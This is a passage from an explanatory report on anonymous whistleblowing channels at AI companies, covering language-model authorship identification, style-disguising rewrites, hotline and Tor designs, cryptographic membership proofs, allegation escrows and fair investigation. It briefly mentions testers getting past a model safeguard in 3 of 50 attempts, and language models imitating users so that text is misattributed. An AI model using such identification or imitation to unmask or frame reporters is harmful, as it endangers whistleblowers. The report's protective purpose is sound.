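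Gloire and Mitra's experiment is closer to the case of a small expert team. They gave a language model only the title and abstract of a scientific paper and asked it to choose the author from five specialists in the same field. It was right 42% of the time, about twice the 20% expected from guessing. Twenty graduate researchers were right 11% of the time, which is worse than chance, so they make a poor baseline. The model, Qwen2.5-72B, is much weaker than the best models of late 2026.

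### Does rewriting help?

Rewriting a report with a language model reduces the risk of identification but does not remove it, because the subject matter still contains many clues to the author. Desai and colleagues had Google's Gemini 4 Argon disguise the style of several kinds of text while preserving the meaning, then tried to identify the authors with the same model and with Claude Opus 5.5. On 398 private peer reviews, accuracy fell from about 41% to 15%. On Reddit comments, Opus 5.5's accuracy fell only from 17% to 10%.

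How well a rewrite hides the writer depends heavily on the instructions given to the model. When Zhang and Zhang had a model paraphrase the news articles, their system's score fell from 0.827 to 0.762. When they first asked the system which features had given the author away, then told the model to change those, the score fell to 0.561, close to guessing. However, they tested this defence against the same system that had suggested the changes, and a different or newer one might detect features it missed.

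An anonymous mailbox also makes the reporter easier to identify over time, because every reply gives an observer another sample of the reporter's writing. Ma, Squicciarini and Rajtmajer (2026), in *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification*, studied this effect with 250 Reddit users. When an attacker had eight unmodified posts from an account, the right user was always among the attacker's top eight guesses. They reduced the risk by choosing rewritten versions of all the posts together, so that the posts would not share a recognisable style. On a separate collection of blogs, with 16 posts per account, the right author was among the top eight guesses 61% of the time, compared with 94% for an older method that rewrote each post separately.

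A reporter should therefore keep her replies short and disguise them as carefully as her first message. But investigators need to ask detailed questions, and there is evidence that a two-way conversation makes an anonymous report more credible. A form with specific questions and brief factual answers would be a reasonable compromise. For example, "Run 14 is missing from the release report" reveals less about its writer than a page of argument about why the omission matters.

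An OpenAI employee who used ChatGPT to rewrite her report would be sending the draft to her employer's servers. She could instead run a downloadable model on her own computer, such as Mistral-Small or Phi-4, which Ma and colleagues used to generate their rewritten texts. She would then have to check the result carefully, because a small change to a technical claim could make a true report false.

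A match in style should never count as proof that someone wrote a report. Desai and colleagues asked Opus 5.5 to imitate Reddit users, giving it only their usernames and the forum. For 45% of the 166 accounts that it knew well and could recognise from real comments, the model attributed at least one of its own imitations to the user it was imitating. A malicious employee could use the same technique to make a report sound like a colleague wrote it.

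### Three designs compared

The main designs for an anonymous channel are a commercial hotline, a submission system on the Tor network, and a human intermediary such as a lawyer or an ombudsperson. An ombudsperson hears concerns in confidence and helps resolve them without taking sides.

| | Commercial hotline | Tor-based system | Lawyer or ombudsperson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who knows or could learn who she is | The vendor, from her connection or voice | Nobody, from the connection alone, if she uses Tor correctly | The intermediary |
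| Whom or what she must trust | The vendor and its contract with the company | Tor, her own device and the people who read the report | The intermediary's discretion and record-keeping |
| What an outsider can check | Contract, retention rules and audits, if published; whether the page works over Tor | Published code, signed releases and audits | Professional standing, who pays, and the terms of engagement |
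| What is hard to check | What the server records each day | Whether the server runs the published code | What the intermediary says in private |

With a commercial hotline, the reporter submits her report through the vendor's web page or by phone. The vendor stores the report and passes it to the company's case manager without the connection data. She and the case manager then exchange messages through the anonymous mailbox. If she phones, an operator may type up the call. This hides her writing style from the company, but the vendor hears her voice and may see her number.

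The hotline vendor works for the company, so a reporter has some reason to doubt the vendor's promises about records. If she opens the reporting page in the Tor Browser, the vendor never receives her home IP address, so she doesn't have to trust a promise not to log it. Any outsider can test whether the page works over Tor by sending a harmless report. Some websites block Tor or require extra checks from people who use it. If a hotline did either, reporters would have to trust its logging policy.

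A source reaches SecureDrop through an address that works only over Tor. The system gives her a codename of seven random words and stores only a scrambled version of it, from which the original is very hard to recover. It encrypts each submission so that only a key kept on an offline computer can open it, and recipients copy the file to that computer to read it. The source later enters her codename to check for replies. If she forgets it, she loses access to the conversation, because nobody can reset it.

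GlobaLeaks offers a similar service and lists corporate compliance among its intended uses. It is easier to use because it also accepts ordinary browsers, but a reporter who uses one loses the protection of Tor. Administrators can require Tor if they think the risk justifies it. GlobaLeaks' developers assume that recipients act in good faith and will protect reporters. That assumption is sensible for a newspaper's journalists but less safe at an AI company, where the recipient may be a colleague of the person accused.

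Anyone can read the code of both SecureDrop and GlobaLeaks. This need not help attackers, because a good system stays secure even if they know everything about it except the key, as Columbia Journalism School's *Guide to SecureDrop* explains. Several SecureDrop developers independently check each release before signing it. Outside specialists have also examined SecureDrop, and 7ASecurity's *Pentest Report* (2024) covers whether the servers collect excessive data, can track users or contain backdoors. GlobaLeaks aims to have at least one independent audit every two years if funding allows, according to its *Security audits* page.

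Even if a reporting system's code is good, a particular company's installation may differ from it. An IT department might routinely place another server in front of the system to filter traffic, which GlobaLeaks' developers discourage because it can undermine anonymity. A company could also modify the reporting page. Tor reduces these risks because it hides the reporter's address even from a server that has been tampered with, and SecureDrop encourages sources to switch off the scripts that a modified page might use to track them. An auditor would need access to the running server to check the rest of the installation.

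Tor-based systems also require more effort from the reporter. SecureDrop's *Threat Model* assumes that the source follows the guidelines and has authentic copies of the Tor Browser and Tails, an operating system that runs from a USB stick and is designed to leave no trace on the computer. Most AI engineers could manage this, but it might put off a recruiter or a contract worker who tests models. If only specialists use the system, each of them has fewer other users to hide among.

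With a human intermediary, the reporter explains the matter in person and shows what evidence she lawfully can. The intermediary writes the report in their own words, leaves out details that would identify her, sends it to the company, and relays any questions and answers. Only the intermediary knows who she is, and they keep that confidential. Of the three designs, only this one lets someone who knows her circumstances warn her that a harmless-looking detail could identify her. The intermediary's rewriting also disguises her style without sending the text to a model.

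Her safety then depends on one person's discretion. A lawyer she hires owes her a professional duty, and attorney-client privilege protects most of what she says in confidence to get legal advice. In the United States, the privilege does not always protect a client's identity, and it does not cover advice sought to commit a crime or fraud. Ombudspersons usually promise confidentiality, but American courts have not consistently given them a similar privilege. If the company pays the ombudsperson, an employee would want to know who can dismiss them and who can read their notes.

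### What "verifiably anonymous" can mean

A company could fairly call its channel verifiably anonymous if the channel would hide a reporter's device and network even when the company and its vendor lied about their records. Reporters would need to be able to use it over Tor, without a company account or phone number. Publishing the software would let specialists look for flaws, and an independent auditor could confirm that the server runs the published version and deletes data on schedule.

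An auditor could also test the channel as a whole. Staff volunteers would submit realistic reports, and the company's security team would try to identify them using its logs, access records and the best language models available. The auditor would publish how often the team succeeded, and compare the results for matters that many people knew about with those for matters that only a few did. Employees would learn much more from this test than from a promise that nobody can see their metadata, because the test would include clues from timing, content and style.

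Even a channel that passed an audit could not protect everyone. A reporter is easier to identify among 12 people than among 400, a manager may remember who objected in a meeting, and a colleague the reporter confided in may reveal her identity. An audit also cannot guarantee that a report will stay anonymous, because newer models may be better at recognizing who wrote a text. Desai and colleagues found that Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 31% of Reddit comments, compared with 17% for Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released less than two months earlier. A company that keeps a report's original wording could try to identify the reporter again with each new model. It could reduce that risk by replacing the text with a summary that the reporter has approved, though she may want to keep her own copy in case she later needs to prove what she wrote.

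Companies should therefore make specific promises that an employee can test, such as "We cannot see your network address, and you can check this." No company can honestly promise that "Nobody will know it was you." A written ban on trying to identify reporters would help with the remaining risk, but an employee cannot check whether her manager has already guessed that she made the report.

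## How can an anonymous reporter prove to be an insider?

An employee can prove that she works for a company without revealing which employee she is. Cryptographers call this a membership proof. The mathematics dates from the 1980s and free software can produce these proofs, but no AI company is known to use them in its reporting channel.

Without a proof, a director or regulator who receives an anonymous report cannot tell whether it came from an employee, a prankster, or a competitor who wants to delay a launch. Five reports about one model could come from five engineers or from one engineer writing five times. Anthropic's reporting page was open to the public internet, according to the employee who described it, so outsiders could presumably have submitted reports. A reporter can show inside knowledge by giving details, but each detail may shrink her anonymity set. With a membership proof,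 she can leave out some of those details, but the proof does not show that her report is true.

### Blind signatures

Membership proofs grew out of the digital signature, which *Security without Identification* (Chaum, 1985) compares to a codebook in two halves. The front half pairs every English word with an unrelated code word, and the back half reverses the pairing. You keep the front half, your private key, and hand out the back half, your public key. If a message decodes into sensible English with the back half, only you could have written it. Real signatures use very large numbers instead of words. An ordinary signature does not help an anonymous reporter, because the public key that confirms it also identifies her.

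Chaum (1983), in *Blind Signatures for Untraceable Payments*, had already described a signature that avoids this problem, which he intended for electronic cash. The signer signs something without seeing it, as if through a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. In the version based on the RSA system, a company publishes two numbers, *n* and *e*, and keeps a third, *d*, secret. All the arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by *n*. With toy values of *n* = 33, *e* = 3 and *d* = 7, it works like this:

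1. An employee picks a token, 5, and a random blinding number, 2. She sends the company 5 × 2³ = 40, which leaves a remainder of 7.
2. The company checks that she is on the staff, calculates 7⁷ and returns the remainder, 28.
3. She divides 28 by her blinding number and gets 14, which is the company's signature on her token.
4. Anyone can check the signature with the public numbers, because 14³ = 2,744 leaves a remainder of 5.

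The company saw only 7 and 28, while the recipient of her report sees 5 and 14. For any other valid token, some blinding number would also have produced 7, so the company's records fit every valid token equally well. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long and extra steps to prevent forgery. *RSA Blind Signatures*, by Denis, Jacobs and Wood, specifies a modern version. According to Persona's *Blind RSA*, the identity-checking company uses this version to issue passes that it cannot connect to their later use.

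A valid token proves that the company vouched for its holder. If every employee gets one token, the recipient can keep a list of used tokens and reject repeats, but each employee can then report only once. Giving every employee ten tokens allows more reports, but then nobody can tell whether two tokens came from the same person.

### Group and ring signatures

In a group signature scheme, each member signs with their own secret key, and a single public key verifies any member's signature. The recipient learns that a member signed the report but not which one. A group manager, who sets up the scheme, can reveal the signer.

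That power could help with accountability, since an outside manager, such as a retired judge, could unmask an employee who knowingly made up an accusation. But hackers could also steal the power, and courts could order the manager to use it. If the company is the manager, the reporter has no anonymity from her employer, which is where she most needs it. *How to Leak a Secret*, by Rivest, Shamir and Tauman, makes this last objection using the example of Bob, a cabinet member in an imaginary country who wants to leak a fact about the prime minister. A group signature would leave him exposed, because the prime minister might control the manager.

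Their alternative, the ring signature, has no manager. Bob needs only the public keys of the colleagues he wants to hide among, and they don't have to agree or even know. A public key works like a one-way function: anyone can run a number through it forwards, but only its owner can run it backwards. To sign a report, he does the following:

1. He picks a random number for each colleague and runs it forwards through that colleague's public key.
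2. He combines the results in a chain of encryption steps whose key depends on the text of the report, leaving a gap for his own result.
3. He calculates the one value for the gap that makes the chain end at the number it started from, which closes it into a ring.
4. He runs that value backwards through his own key to find the number that produces it.

The signature lists everyone's public key, the starting number and one further number per person. The recipient runs all the numbers forwards and checks that the ring closes. If it does, somebody on the list must have used their private key, but Bob's number looks as random as the rest. With *r* people in the ring, the recipient cannot do better than a 1 in *r* guess at who signed. Unlimited computing power would not improve those odds, which is reassuring if a company might keep a report for decades.

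A signature from a ring of 2,000 employees would need 2,000 public keys and more than 2,000 other numbers, which is long but manageable for a computer. The bigger problem for a board is that nobody can tell whether two signatures came from the same person. This protects the reporter, but one engineer could send five reports that appear to come from five people.

### Zero-knowledge proofs and one-time tags

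A zero-knowledge proof lets you convince someone that you know a secret without revealing it. In one illustration, a tunnel splits into two branches that meet at a locked door, and Alice says she knows the code. She enters by a branch of her choice while Bob waits outside, then Bob calls out the branch by which she must return. She can always do this if she knows the code, but if she is bluffing, she succeeds only when she happens to have picked that branch, which is half the time. A bluffer has less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing 20 rounds, and Bob still doesn't know the code at the end. Software can do the equivalent with arithmetic, in a single message.

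Semaphore, a free program whose stated uses include whistleblowing, applies this idea to groups. Each member has a secret number and publishes a "commitment", a scrambled version from which nobody can feasibly recover the number. To send a message, a member proves that she knows the secret number behind one of the commitments on the group's list, without revealing which one.

The program also attaches a tag, which it calculates from her secret and a label such as "October safety reports". All her messages under the same label carry the same tag, which differs from every other member's. Under a new label her tag changes completely, and nobody without her secret can connect it to the old one.

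| Tool | What it proves | Can the recipient spot repeat authors? | Who could unmask the reporter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind signature | The company issued the sender a token | Only if each person gets a single token | Nobody, if the company signs every token with the same key |
| Group signature | A member of the group signed | Only with the manager's help | The group manager |
| Ring signature | The owner of one of the listed keys signed | No | Nobody, from the signature alone |
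| Membership proof with a tag | The sender knows the secret of someone on the list | Yes, under the same label | Anyone who obtains the sender's secret |

### A protocol for a company of 2,000

A company with 2,000 staff could combine a membership proof with a tag. An outside registrar, such as an audit firm, would keep the list.

1. **Enrolment.** When employees join, each of them installs a program on a personal device. It generates a secret, which stays on the device, and a commitment, which goes to the registrar. The registrar checks that each commitment belongs to a real employee. It knows whose commitment is whose, but this gives nothing away because everyone has one.
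2. **Publication.** Every quarter, the registrar publishes all 2,000 commitments. It also scrambles them together in pairs, then scrambles the results in pairs, and so on until one number remains, called the root. Eleven rounds are enough for up to 2,048 entries, so the registrar fills the 48 spare places with blanks.
3. **Reporting.** An engineer writes a report. Her program downloads the whole list, because a request for only her own part of it would show who she is. It then produces a proof and a tag under the label "Q4 2026", and she sends them with the report over Tor.
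4. **Verification.** The recipient, perhaps a regulator, checks the proof against the published root without contacting the company. The proof also covers the text, so it fails if anyone has changed a word.
5. **Comparison.** The recipient compares the tag with those on earlier reports from the same quarter.

Suppose the regulator receives three reports about one model, with tags ending in 58c1, 58c1 and e207. The first two came from the same credential and the third from a different one, so at least two employees are probably concerned, though the regulator still doesn't know their names.

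The recipient has to set the label, because a reporter who could choose her own would get a new tag whenever she wanted one. If the label lasts a year, the recipient can spot more repeat authors than with a shorter one, because a reporter can pose as a new person each time the label changes. But a year-long label also links everything an employee sends that year, which gives anyone studying her writing style a larger sample. The recipient could avoid this tradeoff by asking two reporters, through their anonymous mailboxes, to send new proofs under a label made for one case. This would not always work, because many reporters never return to their mailboxes.

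Tags also help protect a person who reports more than once. Richter and Kusner (2026), in *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers*, studied an auditor who receives reports in confidence and then decides whom to audit. The audited organisation never sees a report, but it sees the audit and may work out who prompted it. By adding randomness to its choices, the auditor can cap how much the audits improve the organisation's chance of correctly guessing whether a particular report exists. The cap grows with the number of reports a person sends, so a cap of 2 percentage points for one report becomes 10 for five. To guarantee protection for people as well as single reports, the auditor must therefore limit how many reports each person can file, and tags allow this without names.

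*mckiev's Shortform*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests a simpler version in which a machine-learning company publishes a list of employees with a cryptographic key for each. Any of them could then report unsafe practices credibly while being "100% sure it's impossible to know who made this post". That claim is too strong, because although the proof hides the engineer among 2,000 people, mentioning a test result that only 12 of them saw would narrow the search to those 12.

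A proof can also cover a smaller group. "One of the 60 people on the safety team" is more persuasive than "one of 2,000 employees", but it leaves a manager fewer people to suspect, so the reporter should be able to choose the group.

### How the protocol can fail

The scheme needs nearly everyone to enrol. Suppose only 200 of the 2,000 staff do, and that enrolment has nothing to do with who saw the test result. The chance that none of the reporter's 11 fellow witnesses has a credential is 0.9¹¹, or about 31%. If none does, her proof identifies her to anyone who knows who enrolled. If only 40 people enrol, the chance rises to 80%.

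Enrolling can itself look suspicious. *Finding Safety in Numbers with Secure Allegation Escrows* (Arun, Kate and colleagues, 2018) warns that someone who expects an accusation could learn a lot from seeing a likely accuser enroll. It suggests that a company could have all employees enroll when they join. This would also help staff like the former insider who told AIWI that managers automatically learned who had taken whistleblowing training.

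A dishonest company could identify a reporter by giving her a version of the list with a unique root, since her proof would work only with that root. In a scheme based on blind signatures, it could sign her token with a key it used for no one else. The defence is to publish a single root or key where all employees and recipients can see it, and to have the reporting program refuse any other.

The company could also add 50 fake employees to the list and use their entries to send reports that soon proved false, until the regulator stopped trusting the channel. An outside registrar can prevent this by checking the entries against payroll records, but employees then have to trust the registrar. If the company left a real employee off the list, her program could warn her that her commitment was missing.

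The "Right to Warn" signatories wanted former staff to have access too. In Semaphore, an administrator can replace a departing member's entry with a blank, and by default a proof based on an old version of the member list stays valid for only an hour. If the company dismissed an employee in the morning, she could lose her credential by the afternoon. A separate list of leavers would preserve her access, but it might contain only a few dozen people, which would make her easier to identify. Keeping leavers on the main list for a couple of years would be safer, although recipients would no longer know whether a reporter still worked at the company.

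Employees will also lose credentials or lend them. A replacement should start working only in the next quarter; otherwise, someone could pretend to lose a credential and get two tags under one label. Lending is harder to stop. An engineer who borrows a colleague's credential can pass for two people, so different tags prove only that two credentials were used. *An operational architecture for privacy-by-design in public service applications* (2020) notes that deterring people from sharing anonymous credentials seems to require some way of linking their uses. Tags provide some of this linking, because reports sent with a borrowed credential appear to come from the same source as the lender's own.

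A stolen secret is worse than a lost one because anyone who has it can recalculate its tags and find every report the employee sent with it, including old ones. She should keep it off her work laptop, and the program could replace it every quarter and erase the old one. Ring signatures of the kind Rivest and colleagues designed do not have this weakness, since even someone with every private key could not tell who signed.

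### Proofs from company accounts

An employee whose company offers no credentials may be able to use something it has already given her, such as an email account. In 2025, engineers at Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab built prototypes for this with Psst, a nonprofit that helps technology workers raise concerns. Trapp, in *Selfhood in the Shadows*, describes three methods:

- **A signed email.** Many companies' mail servers automatically add a cryptographic signature to outgoing messages to combat spam. The tool makes up a random grocery list, which the employee emails from her work account to her personal one. She then uploads the email, and a server checks the company's signature and the list. The list shows that she sent the message herself and did not simply receive it from someone at the company.
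- **A LinkedIn account.** LinkedIn lets users verify a work email address. A browser extension proves that LinkedIn's page shows a verified address at the company, while hiding the name and the rest of the address. Former employees can use this method if they verified the address before they left.
- **The office network.** Large companies have known blocks of internet addresses. The employee connects from the office, and the tool disguises her traffic as a visit to an ordinary website. The server sees a company address and gives her a signed token to use later.

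These methods need no cooperation from the employer, but each has weaknesses. A visitor on the office network could pass as staff, and small companies often have no block of IP addresses of their own. The grocery-list email normally contains the sender's address, so the reporter has to trust the server that checks it. Since the code is public, an employer might search sent mail for lists in the same style. An email account shows access to the company's systems, but its owner might be an intern or a contractor who has never worked on a model.

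StealthNote, a message board, uses Google logins instead. When an employee signs in with a work account, Google issues a signed token containing her name and email address. Aztec's *StealthNote* explains how the program puts a fingerprint of her message into the token and uses a zero-knowledge proof to keep her name and address private. Readers can confirm that someone at the company wrote the message. *Nozee* describes a similar tool and contrasts it with Blind, a popular employee forum that asks for users' work email addresses. StealthNote works only for organisations that use Google's workplace accounts. Its host can remove messages, as *Today's Ring Signatures and Related Tools* points out. The employer's administrators may also be able to see which outside services staff sign in to.

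The same kind of cryptography is already used elsewhere on a large scale. According to HackerNoon's *Brief Introduction of Semaphore*, Semaphore protects users of Worldcoin, a digital identity project co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman. But neither OpenAI's published policy for its Integrity Line nor Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy describes a way for anonymous employees to prove that they work at the company.

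### Allegation escrows

An allegation escrow helps an employee who is afraid to report first, whereas a membership proof helps one whom nobody would otherwise believe. The escrow keeps a report sealed until a set condition is met, usually the arrival of another report about the same matter. Ayres and Unkovic, in *Information Escrows* (2012), argued that escrows could reduce the "first-mover disadvantage" that keeps people with important information silent. For example, a victim of harassment could leave a complaint with a trusted intermediary, who would forward it only if someone else complained about the same person.

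Callisto, a nonprofit, put the idea into practice at American universities. Students could record a sexual assault and ask for its release only if another student named the same perpetrator. Arun and colleagues cite figures from when Callisto served 13 universities: survivors who visited its site were five times as likely to report as those who did not, and the average delay before reporting fell from 11 months to 4. The fivefold difference is weak evidence, because people who look up a reporting site are probably more inclined to report anyway. By 2022 Callisto had offered its tools to more than half a million students on 38 campuses, according to its *Revolutionizing Support for Survivors of Sexual Assault*. It later announced that it would probably have to close for lack of money. This is a risk for any similar system, because sealed reports are of little use if the organisation holding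 them closes.

The early version of Callisto also required users to trust one organisation with everything. In *Callisto*, Rajan, Qin and colleagues (2018) designed a replacement in which users encrypt their reports, and a lawyer can decrypt them only after two people name the same perpetrator. Arun and colleagues found two gaps in this design. One of its servers learns who is making an accusation, though not against whom. An accused person who broke into the database could also enter their own name to find out whether anyone had reported them.

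Secure Allegation Escrows splits each report and its author's identity among several independent organisations. Attackers who control fewer than half of them learn nothing about a sealed report. The organisations also file dummy reports at random times to hide when real ones arrive. Each reporter sets a threshold, which is the smallest group of matching reports in which hers can be opened. If three people set thresholds of 2, 3 and 5, all three reports stay sealed. If a fourth person then sets a threshold of 3, the system opens the reports with thresholds of 2, 3 and 3, because a group of three satisfies each of them. The report with a threshold of 5 stays sealed.

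Release also reveals the reporters' real names to the authority that receives the reports. Arun and colleagues designed it this way to deter people from filing false accusations to discover the real ones. The system therefore only delays identification, which an AI employee should know before she uses it. They also suggested that someone accusing an employer might want a threshold of 50, because one or two fellow accusers would offer little protection, but the engineer whose team has six members could never reach that number.

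*Conditional Disclosure as a Coordination Device* (Cashman, 2026) analyses a related arrangement, in which people sign a statement that stays secret until enough of them have joined. In its model, this attracts more signers than open signing only if retaliation weakens as the group grows, a few people are committed from the start, and signers trust whoever holds the list, since a fake scheme could collect names for the employer. Organisers also need spare signatures if some signers might be infiltrators who later withdraw publicly. For example, if ten signers are enough to be safe and up to three might withdraw, the threshold should be 13.

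Psst runs an escrow that employees of AI companies can use now. Its "safe", which opened in January 2025, lets insiders talk to a lawyer immediately or leave information until someone else raises a similar concern. Time reported that Psst connects the two people only if both agree. In August 2025, Psst's staff were still comparing reports manually while they developed software to do it, according to Semafor's *Nonprofit connects tech whistleblowers to improve AI oversight*.

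The Harvard engineers built a prototype for this too. It encrypts a report on the sender's device and divides it among independent servers, which release their pieces to the chosen recipient when enough matching reports arrive. Two reports match if they name the same company and have the same issue tag. Applied Social Media Lab's *Identity Verification and Collective Safety with Psst* gives "AI safety" as an example of a tag, which is so broad for an AI company that the system would match a report about stolen model weights with one about a missing test result at the same company, and open both. If the tags were narrower, two people worried about the same test might describe it differently and never match.

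### Should an urgent warning wait for a second reporter?

An escrow works poorly for urgent warnings. Suppose the engineer seals her report two weeks before a launch, and each of her five teammates has an independent 10% chance of filing a matching one in that time. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, which leaves a 59% chance that the model launches before anyone reads her warning. She may also do less to raise the concern elsewhere because she feels she has already reported it.

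Callisto looked for people who harm several victims, so a second report was a real possibility. But a dangerous test result may have only one witness, and a single log file may prove it. Cashman acknowledges that his model does not fit cases where one report is enough.

Waiting makes more sense for problems that build up slowly. One employee who feels pressure to soften a risk assessment may doubt her own judgement, and a company can dismiss her complaint as a quarrel with her manager. Six similar complaints from different teams over a year would be much harder to dismiss. A delay of a few months would also probably do less harm.

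An escrow for AI companies could serve both kinds of reporter if it accepted a date as a condition for release. The engineer could ask for her report to be released when a colleague files a matching one or three days before the launch, whichever comes first. Unlike the design by Arun and colleagues, the escrow would have to leave out her name when it released the report. According to AIWI's directory, Psst can fast-track urgent cases, so an employee with a deadline can also speak to one of its lawyers without waiting.

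If many employees share a concern, an outside body could hold what Cashman calls a "credible poll", which publishes a verified count of supporters without their names, and get an answer within days. The body might ask all 2,000 staff whether they know of a serious test result missing from the release report. Membership proofs would keep outsiders from voting, and tags would stop anyone from voting twice. No employee would have to wait for a colleague to come forward first, and even three yes votes would give the board a reason to ask for the logs.

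## How can an anonymous claim be tested fairly?

An investigator can test many anonymous claims without knowing who made them, because the best evidence is often in the company's own records. The claim only has to be good enough to justify an investigation. The investigator must avoid exposing the reporter and must give the accused a chance to reply before judging them.

### Investigating the missing result

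Suppose the engineer on the team of six reports that a test result is missing from the release report. The steps below are one reasonable way to handle her claim. They draw partly on ASIC's *Attachment to CP 321* (2019), draft guidance on whistleblower policies from Australia's companies regulator.

The case manager first checks when the launch is, who approved the release report and so should stay out of the case, and how easily someone could work out who sent the anonymous claim. ASIC recommends assessing that last risk for every anonymous report, including whether the investigation itself might identify the reporter. It also says investigators should be independent of the reporter, the accused and the department involved.

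Her report contains three claims: that the test took place, that its result is missing, and that somebody removed it to protect the launch date. Records can probably settle everything except the motive. The case manager should have the logs and drafts for the whole release preserved before asking anyone about them, in case somebody deletes a file.

The case manager next uses the anonymous mailbox to ask the reporter which run it was, whether she saw the result herself or heard about it, and whether anyone gave a reason for leaving it out. The last question gives her a chance to mention the fault that a colleague may have found in the test. The case manager should also ask which of the planned steps might point to her. Under ASIC's final guidance, a company's policy should tell reporters that they can refuse any question they feel could reveal their identity, according to Mallesons' *ASIC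 gives guidance on whistleblower policies*. Because most anonymous reporters never log back in, the reporting form should ask the essential questions at the start.

The investigator then compares the list of test runs with the release report and its earlier drafts. There may be no such run, or there may be a note withdrawing the result because of a fault. Or an early draft may include the result and a later one omit it, and the version history may show who deleted the passage. In that case, the investigator can confirm the omission without relying on the engineer's word.

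After checking the records, the investigator interviews people who worked on several different tests and asks them all the same questions: how results get into the release report, who can remove one, and whether they remember any being left out. The investigator shouldn't ask whether anyone sent an anonymous report, because the engineer will be among those interviewed and would have to lie or give herself away.

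The man who wrote the release report then sees the evidence, including the run number, the log and the drafts, and gets time to answer. He may say the test was faulty and produce a message to support this. A specialist from outside the release team can check by rerunning the test. If the fault was real, the accusation of a cover-up fails, though the release report may still need a sentence explaining why the result was withdrawn. If there was no fault, the investigator must find out whether he knew that, because an honest mistake would have left the same gap in the report.

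### Why a wide audit protects the reporter

An investigator who asks about only one test can expose the person who reported it. Suppose 40 tests went into the release, each run by a different team of six. If the investigator requests the logs of a single test, that team's manager has six suspects. If the investigator requests all 40, any of 240 people could equally be the reporter. ASIC suggests this kind of "broad review" of a subject or work area to protect a reporter's identity.

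Reviewing all 40 tests at three hours each takes 120 hours, compared with three for the reported test alone, and the model might launch before the review ends. A compromise is to review the reported test and nine others chosen at random, which takes 30 hours and leaves 60 people who could have made the report. The investigator can look at the reported test early, as long as nobody outside the investigation can see the order.

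If a company audits only after reports, even a very broad audit reveals that somebody has reported something. Richter and Kusner address this by adding randomness to the auditor's choices. A company could do so by also auditing releases that nobody has reported. Suppose 5 releases in every 100 prompt a report, and the company audits those five and a random fifth of the other 95, which is 19 more. A manager who assumes that an audit followed a report will be right in 5 of 24 cases, or about 21%. The company would have to do nearly five times as many audits.

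*Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (2019) supports this approach with a game-theoretic model in which someone who might misbehave can threaten to retaliate against a potential whistleblower if the authority intervenes. If the authority responds too readily to reports, an intervention reveals that the whistleblower reported, so the threat deters reporting. A successful policy must therefore make interventions weaker evidence of a report. An authority could do this by ignoring some reports, but that would be reckless if a report might concern a dangerous model. Extra audits have the same effect without requiring the authority to ignore any reports.

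Labour inspectors have long worked under a similar rule. The International Labour Organization (ILO)'s *Convention (No. 81) concerning Labour Inspection in Industry and Commerce* requires them to keep the source of a complaint "absolutely confidential" and to give the employer no hint that a complaint prompted their visit. Routine visits make this secrecy much easier to maintain. The ILO's *Guidelines on general principles of labour inspection* (2023) also recommend balancing complaint-driven inspections with proactive ones, because the most vulnerable workers often don't complain. Random audits at an AI company could likewise find omissions that nobody dared to report.

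A wide audit does little for someone whom colleagues already suspect, and ASIC wants companies to warn reporters of that risk.

### How much do two reports prove?

A second report can make a claim much more likely to be true, but only if it adds independent evidence. Suppose an investigator initially thinks there is a 30% chance that a release report omits a serious result. The investigator then receives an anonymous report of a kind that is four times as likely to arrive if the claim is true as if it is false.

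In a hypothetical set of 1,000 such releases, 300 are missing a serious result, and 40% of those prompt a report, which makes 120 reports. Nothing is missing from the other 700, but 10% of them prompt a mistaken or malicious report, which makes 70 more. The claim is therefore true in 120 of the 190 cases with a report, or 63%.

A second report, independent of the first and equally strong, would arrive in 40% of the 120 true cases (48) and 10% of the 70 false ones (7). The claim is true in 48 of these 55 cases, or 87%.

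The same calculation is quicker with odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, the number of times likelier it is if the claim is true:

3:7 × 4 = 12:7 (63%), and 12:7 × 4 = 48:7 (87%)

If the engineer wrote both reports, the investigator should keep the probability that the claim is true at 63%. Someone who is mistaken can repeat a claim as easily as someone who is right, so the repetition has a likelihood ratio of about 1. A membership proof with a tag could show that both reports came from the same credential.

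Reports from two different people may not be independent, because both may have heard the same rumour. If the second report is then only 1.5 times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, the odds that the claim is true become 18:7, or 72%. The case manager should therefore ask each reporter how they know.

Records can count for more than either report. If the investigator finds a log entry that is 20 times as likely to exist if the claim is true than if it is false, that entry alone raises the claim's probability from 30% to 90%. Evidence can also clear someone. If a search after the first report finds no trace of the test, and that result is ten times as likely when the claim is false, the probability falls from 63% to about 15%.

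Severe punishments can make multiple reports less reliable as corroboration. In a theoretical model, Pei and Strulovici (*Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility*, 2019) found that potential accusers have an incentive to coordinate when a convicted offender faces a punishment much larger than the benefit of the crime. Each becomes more willing to report if others will too, and their reports can become almost uninformative. One remedy in the model is a lighter punishment. An AI company could apply this by usually responding to a well-founded report with a corrected document or a repeated test, and reserving dismissal for proven deception.

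The percentages are imprecise because they depend on the investigator's own estimates. Writing them down still helps the company spot double counting and match its response to the evidence. A 63% chance that a serious result is missing easily justifies pulling the logs, and perhaps holding a launch for a day, but it is far too low to justify punishing anyone. Even at 87%, about one such claim in eight would be false.

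### Claims of fact and claims of judgement

The calculation works for a claim such as "the company skipped a test", which is either true or false. It is much harder to apply to "the safeguards are inadequate". Suppose two specialists agree that testers got past a safeguard in 3 of 50 attempts. One thinks this is acceptable because the company also monitors users for misuse. The other thinks a single successful attacker could do too much harm. More logs won't settle this, because the specialists disagree about how much risk to accept.

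The case manager should separate the factual parts of a report from the judgements. An investigator can establish how many attempts succeeded and whether the people who approved the launch knew the number. Specialists who did not make the original decision can then assess the judgements. They should write down their views before discussing them, so that the most senior person doesn't sway the rest. They should also say what evidence would change their minds. The decision maker should answer them in writing, and any dissent should stay on file.

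OpenAI tells staff that not every AI safety concern will be resolved to their complete satisfaction, because people can disagree in good faith. It asks them to consider whether a decision was made with good intent, sound reasoning and meaningful debate. If it was, OpenAI says, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". This standard is fair to managers who have to make hard decisions, but a careful discussion can still reach a dangerous conclusion. A judgement about a severe risk therefore deserves a new review of its substance as well as of the process behind it.

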